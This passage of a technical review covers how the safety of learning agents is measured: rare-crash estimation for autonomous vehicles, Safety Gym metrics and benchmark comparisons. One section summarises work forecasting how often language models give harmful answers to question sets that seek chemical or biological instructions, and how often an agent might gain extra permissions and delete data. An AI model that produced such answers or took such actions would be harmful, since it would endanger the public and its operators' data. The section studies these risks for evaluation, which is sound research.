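Traffic runs can be long, and every nearby driver makes a choice several times a second. Liu and Feng note that importance sampling can become very inefficient in such complicated scenes, which is why many methods handle only short encounters with a few vehicles. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reduced the problem by changing the simulated drivers' behavior only at critical moments. At those moments, one driver near the car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network has learned. At all other steps, every driver behaves naturally and the weight is 1, so far fewer weights multiply together.

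The network would learn very little from ordinary driving, where a crash is rarely close. The researchers therefore removed the uncritical steps from its training data. In one highway test, this removed 99.78% of all steps. In a related task, where the aim was to cause as many crashes as possible, the same learning algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data but succeeded when trained on only the critical steps.

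In a simulated 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in six million runs with natural traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million of these runs, compared with an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic. Feng and colleagues then put a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two empty test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million drives on each.

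More crashes don't always give a better estimate. In an earlier design, the traffic network gathered its own training data, and crashes became more common as it learned, but the estimated crash rate was too low. A fixed data-gathering policy corrected this. The researchers could see the error because they had results from natural simulated traffic to compare with. No such comparison was possible on the test tracks, where a type of crash that never appeared in 117 drives would not have widened the reported margin of error.

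In a follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of Autoware on about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban course. They estimated 0.00301 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate for an average human driver. A rate this high is easier to measure because ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, compared with about 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver.

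The tests also uncovered faults nobody was looking for. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an encroaching vehicle and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. The crash rate excludes perception errors because the simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every vehicle.

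This method makes an assumption much like that of Uesato and colleagues. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), it rates each possible move by a nearby vehicle as

$$\text{criticality}=\Pr(\text{move})\times\Pr(\text{crash}\mid\text{move})$$

and uses a model of human driving in place of the tested car to estimate the second probability. The test therefore concentrates on situations that are dangerous for people. If a driving system brakes for no reason beside a harmless lorry, the model will see little danger in the lorry and the test will seldom add more of them.

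### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

A language model can pass a test of 1,000 questions and still give a dangerous answer when it receives billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict such answers from the small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measure each question's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior. This is much more informative than a pass or a fail, because one response may be a refusal even if one in 10,000 would be harmful. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate the elicitation probability directly from the model's word-by-word probabilities.

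They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

$$\ln(\text{share of questions scoring above }\psi)=a\psi+b$$

They then extend the line to larger numbers of questions. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, predicts a line like this for many distributions.

Suppose that among 1,000 test questions, the highest probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth-highest is one in a million. The tenth-highest is roughly the highest we would expect among 100 questions. Going from 100 questions to 1,000 therefore lowers $-\ln p$ for the highest probability from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If each further tenfold increase also lowers it by a third, the highest probability would be about 0.2% among 10,000 questions and about 1.7% among 100,000.

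Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000 questions. Most of the questions tried to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

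They also forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer, which can be high even when no question is especially dangerous. If 500,000 questions each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 39%. These forecasts, made from tests of 1,000 questions, were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

Nobody has to find the dangerous questions in advance to make these forecasts, but the forecasts rely on the line continuing past the last observed point. A new kind of attack that appears once in 50,000 questions would probably not show up in the ten highest scores out of 1,000. Jones and colleagues checked deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They also assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, whereas real attackers adapt.

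Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, return to importance sampling to estimate how often a model's own randomness leads to a certain output from one fixed prompt. They adjust a copy of the model until the output becomes common, then use importance weights to work out how often the original model would produce it.

The copy can't learn from examples of an event that happens once in a billion responses, so it trains on a related signal. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the signal could be how likely the agent is to issue a delete command. A signal that is too broad wastes samples on harmless deletions, but one that is too narrow is worse because it can miss some of the ways the event happens and make the estimate too low. The method also penalises the copy for concentrating on a few versions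 of the event.

Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events on two small language models. For one group of events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the training of the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The researchers chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, so they could check the estimates. They warn that the weights of the sampled responses can look stable even when the copy has missed an important way for the event to happen.

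## Comparing methods on benchmarks and in unseen environments

If one research group reports that its robot fell 50 times while learning, and another reports that its trained robot has a crash rate of 1%, nobody can tell which method is safer. The groups counted different things and probably gave their robots different tasks. A shared benchmark gives every method the same task, but researchers can still disagree about which failures to count and how much an agent may know beforehand, and both choices can change how the methods rank.

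### What Safety Gym counts

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. Its simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases and moving obstacles. Three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles make 18 environments with safety constraints. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorise one safe route. In tests by Ray and colleagues, each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 steps with an unsafe interaction per episode.

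They recommend three measurements for every training run:

- **Final reward**, the average total reward per episode at the end of training.
- **Final cost**, the average total cost per episode at the end of training.
- **Cost rate**, the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of training steps.

An agent that exactly meets the budget on average has a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025. Over the simpler robots' ten million training steps, that is 250,000 unsafe steps.

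Ray and colleagues count training cost because they expect some problems, especially those involving people, to be too hard to simulate. Designers would then have to train agents in the real world, where an unsafe step does the same harm whenever it happens. The cost rate therefore includes cost that is within budget. They chose a rate over a total to make runs of different lengths comparable, but they acknowledge that early damage affects the rate less as a run gets longer. If a robot takes 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none afterwards, its cost rate is 0.1 after a million steps and 0.01 after ten million, although the damage is the same. The rate also hides instability, because a run whose episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate as one with a cost of 25 in every episode.

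In tests, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) earned 78% of ordinary PPO's reward but still had 59% of its excess cost. The Lagrangian version of PPO had far less excess cost but earned only 24% of ordinary PPO's reward.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium* because a software package the original needed was no longer maintained. They added new robots, speed-limit tasks, multi-agent tasks, more realistic camera images and a library of 16 algorithms. Their main tables compare final reward and final cost under a cost limit of 25, but leave out the cost rate. A separate chart shows that during training, the cost of Lagrangian PPO was often far above or below the limit, while the cost of CPO stayed closer to it.

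### Three methods and three winners

The numbers in this table are invented. Each method trains a warehouse robot for the same number of steps, spread over 100,000 episodes.

| Invented method | Falls during training | Final crash rate | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **10** | 1% | 70 |
| B | 20,000 | **0.01%** | 50 |
| C | 3,000 | 3% | **95** |

Method A has the fewest failures during training, and method C earns the highest reward. Method B has the most failures during training but the lowest crash rate afterwards.

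Ray and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing between agents in which any agent within budget beats any agent over budget. Between two agents within budget, one wins if it is better on either final reward or cost rate and at least as good on the other. With a budget of 0.02 falls per episode, the rule eliminates C and ranks A above B, even though B's finished robot is 100 times less likely to fall, because all final costs under the budget count as equally good.

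That suits a designer who has set an acceptable level of harm and doesn't need to go below it. A designer who wants the fewest falls overall needs to know how many deliveries the robot will make. After 100,000 deliveries, A's total is about 1,010 falls and B's is about 20,010. After ten million, A's is about 100,010 and B's is about 21,000. B has the lower total once the robot has made more than roughly two million deliveries.

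### Unequal starting points and budgets

Studies often leave out failures that happen before training officially starts, as several tests of safety critics did. *CAPSULE* (2026) describes a method that learns a model of the robot's dynamics from recorded data before training begins. The method had far fewer violations than its rivals on simulated walking and hopping tasks. The count covers only ten test episodes after each update, so it excludes the training episodes and any failures during data collection.

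*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training violations only for its own method, on the grounds that the rival methods have no such quantity in their problem formulation. A researcher could still count how often the rivals' agents broke the rule, whatever their algorithms were designed to optimise.

Extra knowledge can make a method look better than its learning algorithm is. One fair solution is to give every method the same knowledge, as in the SOOPER experiments, where all methods started from the same prior policy. Another is to include the failures that produced the knowledge in the method's training total. If the knowledge came from a simulator or an engineer's model, there may be no failures to add, but researchers should still report which methods had it.

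Different cost limits also make results hard to compare. A policy with an average cost of 20 is safe under the usual limit of 25. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) sets the limit at 10 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on tasks from two other benchmarks, so the same policy would exceed both limits. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the limit at zero.

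The budget also affects the reward. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained agents that take the budget as an input and so don't need retraining when it changes. In one version, a simulated car had separate budgets for three kinds of cost. On a crowded course, it earned a reward of about −0.3 when all three budgets were zero and 14.2 when each was 15. This difference between runs of the same trained agents is larger than the gap between many competing algorithms.

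The same algorithm can give different results in different implementations. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on PointGoal1, a task in which a simple robot drives to goals past danger zones. The average cost was 1.1 times the limit in their own implementation and about twice the limit in the other two. A new method can therefore appear to beat an old one because its developers compared it with a weak implementation.

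### Agents that are safe because they do little

A warehouse robot that never leaves its charging station has no training failures and a crash rate of zero. Under the rule that Ray and colleagues suggest, another agent can rank above it only if that agent also had no failures during training.

In benchmark results, safe methods sometimes earn little or no reward. With Doggo, Safety Gym's four-legged robot, Lagrangian PPO earned almost no reward, although ordinary PPO learned to walk and reach goals. On the easier version of Doggo's goal task in Safety-Gymnasium, two of the safe methods have a reward of 0.00 and a cost of 0.00, so they would rank first in a table that listed only costs.

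*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) plots cumulative training violations beside reward. CPQ, one of the rival methods, had the fewest violations but failed to learn an acceptable policy. On three of the four tasks, the paper's own method had about as many violations as the next safest rival and earned more reward.

Comparing crash rates at equal reward is even more informative. If two robots each deliver 50 parcels an hour, the one that crashes less often is safer at that job. If one delivers 50 and the other only five, the slower robot may crash less often only because it does less.

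### What an average cost leaves out

The standard benchmarks measure the average number of unsafe steps per episode, which may not show how many episodes contain an unsafe step. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step and 1,000 steps per episode, an average cost of 25 could mean that every episode has 25 unsafe steps, or that 2.5% of episodes are unsafe at every step and the rest have no unsafe steps.

This puts methods that try to prevent every failure at a disadvantage. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to survive without a violation, then tests them on Safety-Gymnasium, which scores total cost. The agents had far fewer violations than those trained with an unconstrained method. But on one task, a version with a fixed penalty either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. The paper attributes this to a mismatch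 between the two ways of measuring safety.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, calculate the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes as well as the overall average. A policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten passes the usual test with an overall average of 10, but its average over the worst 10% is 100.

Five standard algorithms were retested on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with each final policy run for 100 episodes without exploration. In every case, the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. On PointGoal1, CPO passed the usual test because its average cost of 19 was under the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged a cost of 139, and it earned only 2.9 points. Three other algorithms earned about 25 points, but their average costs exceeded the limit.

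Stricter constraints didn't solve the problem on that task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of methods, including some that penalised the worst episodes directly. As the penalties grew, the reward approached zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had a cost above about 130. On two speed-limit tasks, several methods kept the worst episodes within the limit and still earned a good reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A runner can slow down a little, but in a navigation task the dangers may lie on the way to the goal.

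Another useful measurement is the catastrophe rate, which *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* defines as the share of episodes whose cost exceeds four times the budget. In a test with a simulated car, the rate was 13.2% for Lagrangian PPO and 12.7% for a version that also used a vision-language model. The new version did better in four of six matched pairs of runs and worse in two, so the paper reports no detectable improvement.

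### Where the leading methods stand

Moghimi and Ávila Pires's agents have some of the strongest recent results on Safety-Gymnasium. Their method, UCP, penalises only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget, so a low-cost episode can't offset a high-cost one. The agent also tracks the cost it has already incurred. UCP stayed within the average cost limit of 25 and beat all rival methods by a large margin on all 16 navigation tasks. It matched or beat them on six speed-limit tasks. On CarGoal1, where a car drives to goals past danger zones, it earned 33.3 points. The best earlier methods within the limit earned 29.1 with a learned model of the environment and 22.1 without one.

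The researchers also report how often each version exceeded the limit on CarGoal1, from five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

| Version | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over the limit | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP trained for one budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| UCP with a constraint on average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |

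All three versions pass the benchmark's test. The version with a constraint on average cost gets slightly more reward than the other two, but it exceeds the cost limit in more than a third of episodes.

These figures imply that the worst tenth of episodes cost at most about 31 on average for standard UCP, because 9.4% of episodes average 31.4 and the rest cost no more than 25. For the version with a constraint on average cost, the worst tenth must average at least 46. Severe episodes are therefore not inevitable in navigation, although CarGoal1 has a different robot from the task on which Tetteh and Fleming's stricter constraints failed. Standard UCP still breaks the limit in about one episode in 11, which is far from safe if each violation could destroy the car.

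The lowest costs come from speed-limit and similar control tasks. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* reports high rewards and near-zero costs for its method, JointSAC, in all 11 environments. The evaluation used five trained agents per environment, each tested on 300 episodes. The highest average cost was 0.03. If each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, up to 3% of episodes could still include a violation.

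*CRAX* compared seven safe learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and no method did best on all of them. Each agent trained for 500 million steps. Learning safe behavior from camera images remains largely unsolved on this benchmark. *CRAX* runs up to 200 times faster than comparable benchmarks because it simulates on graphics processors, and it reports violations during training as well as final results.

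### Familiar dangers in unfamiliar places

Safety Gym generates new layouts throughout training, but a designer may have only a few warehouses in which to train an agent. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, studied agents that learn about a danger in a few simulated environments and then get a single attempt in a new one. The dangers, goals and rules stay the same, and only the layout changes.

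Their first environment was a five-by-five grid with one square of lava and one goal. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for touching the lava, and the episode ended after 50 steps if the agent did neither. In the harder version, the agent could see only the squares near it and had to uncover the map as it moved. The researchers counted touching the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure.

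One study trained deep Q-networks (DQNs) for a million episodes and tested them greedily on new maps. Agents that performed perfectly on their training maps still walked into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 maps. They had learned what to do on particular maps without fully learning to avoid lava.

Two changes helped. The first was an *ensemble* of nine DQNs that started with different random weights and trained separately. The agent averaged their Q-values and took the action with the highest average. In one example, a single network gave stepping into the lava the highest Q-value, but the average of all nine did not. If each network had an independent 10% chance of choosing a fatal action, a majority of the nine would choose one only about once in 1,100 decisions. But networks trained on the same maps tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit is smaller.

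The second was a blocker, trained on every state and action from the agent's training to predict whether a catastrophe would follow. On a new map, the blocker checked the agent's preferred action. If the predicted risk was too high, it checked the next best, and it ended the episode if no action passed. This reduced catastrophes, but when trained on more than 100 maps, the agent reached the goal less often than an ordinary DQN. Kenton and colleagues think the blocker was probably too cautious.

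They then used a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. They trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Combining the five agents' choices slightly reduced deaths with 10 training levels but made little difference with more. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, did worse than ordinary PPO. They didn't try a blocker in this game.

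They suspect that timing explains the difference. In the grid, the fatal action is the step into the lava. In CoinRun, the character jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and nothing it does in the air can save it, so a blocker trained to recognise the last action before a death would probably intervene too late.

The ensemble was still useful as a warning. Each PPO agent estimates how much reward will follow from the current state, and Kenton and colleagues combined the five estimates into a score:

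$$U=\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma$$

where μ is their average, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β set how much each counts. The agent would ask a person for help when the score crossed a threshold. On 1,000 new levels, including σ made it easier to predict a death one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less when the researchers asked for a prediction up to ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

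A warning one step before the character reaches the lava has limited value as a call for help. The character is usually already in the air by then, so a person with the same controls couldn't save it. The warning would be more useful on a machine with an emergency stop or a safety harness.

### Two controllers and a fuller report

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, report more than most studies do, although one important number is missing. Their system has a regular controller that tries to finish the task quickly and an emergency controller that tries to keep the agent in a set of safe states. The emergency controller maximises

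$$\lambda=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\ln\Pr(\text{no unsafe state in the first } n \text{ steps})$$

assuming that the regular controller makes the worst possible choices. An agent that survives each step with probability 0.999 has a λ of about −0.001, and one that never fails has a λ of 0. The regular controller learns more slowly, so the emergency controller's behavior has time to settle.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm eventually finds a perfectly safe emergency policy if one exists. The guarantee applies to the policy that results from unlimited training, run with exploration off, so it does not cover exploration during training or a policy trained for a limited time.

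The experiments tested the new method on a small grid with three unsafe cells and on a simplified CarGoal task with one fixed layout and 169 safe states. At each step, the emergency controller chose between Normal, which let the agent move freely, and Shield, which kept it in place if its move would have been unsafe. Both rival methods had the same choices and safety information, and every method trained with the same 100 random seeds. The new method had a high probability of reaching the goal and no violations in either environment. The rivals reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities.

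Lin and colleagues report their results well. They plot the task cost, the probability of reaching the goal and the probability of a violation over the course of training, so a reader can see that the agent isn't safe merely because it stands still. Both environments have few enough states to calculate the probabilities directly, so the zero probability of a violation isn't the result of lucky test episodes.

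The training curves, however, show how policies saved during training performed with exploration off, so they leave out failures that occurred during training. The emergency controller chose at random 10% of the time during training, so even after learning to prefer Shield, it would choose Normal on 5% of steps. On the grid, that is about 7,500 of the 150,000 steps in each run, and some of them may have led into unsafe cells. Counting entries into unsafe cells during training would have measured these failures.

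Shield is also a blocker built into the environment, so a policy that always chose it would have no violations even if it had learned nothing else. The new method still had to learn to choose Shield, which the other methods often failed to do. An "always Shield" policy would have been a useful comparison.
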